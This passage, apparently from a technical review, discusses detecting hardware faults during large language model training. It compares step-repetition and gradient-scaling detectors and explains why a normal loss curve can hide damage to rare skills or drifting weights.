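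Repeating only suspicious steps takes less computation. Altenbernd and colleagues repeat a step when the typical size of Adam's weight changes jumps, and a smaller jump is enough if the gradient norm has jumped too. In their tests, each undetected fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. The detector brought the final loss back to normal in all three models and added about 1 per cent to the running time. However, they switched the fault off during the repeated step, whereas a real defect might persist.

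The same method did less well when Xia and colleagues tested it against their own. With 10 wrong values per fault, it removed only about 40 per cent of the rise in final loss. Their method repeats the query and key calculations, checks the size of each block's output and scales the gradients. It kept the loss close to normal and added 1.7 to 6.8 per cent to the running time, although its alarms caught only 41 to 43 per cent of the forward faults of this size. A detector can therefore miss most faults and still prevent most of the damage, if the effects of the missed faults fade.

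### Why a normal loss curve is not enough

The loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, so damage to a rare skill can be hard to see in it. If a fault raises the loss by 5 on one token in 10,000, for example on the names of chemical compounds, the average rises by only 0.0005. That is less than the variation of about 0.002 in final loss between fault-free runs in the LLaMA tests that differed only in their random starting weights.

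*LLM-PRISM* provides direct evidence of hidden damage. In some runs, the loss curve looked normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of the healthy model. In others, the loss jumped and then recovered. Models from both groups had nearly normal perplexity but scored lower than fault-free models on tests of reading and of working out what a pronoun refers to. The training program's check for undefined values cannot detect the steady drift in weights, because every number remains finite.

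A jump in the loss is weak evidence of a hardware fault, since bad data or an unstable learning rate can also make the loss jump. Engineers at ByteDance started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss jumped at different steps in some runs and not at all in others, which suggested a defective GPU rather than a bug in the code.

Even when a fault shows up in the loss, it shows up late. Zheng and colleagues recorded the intermediate values on a defective GPU and found the first wrong ones well before the loss changed. A team that restarts from the last checkpoint before the loss jumps may therefore reload weights that the fault has already altered.
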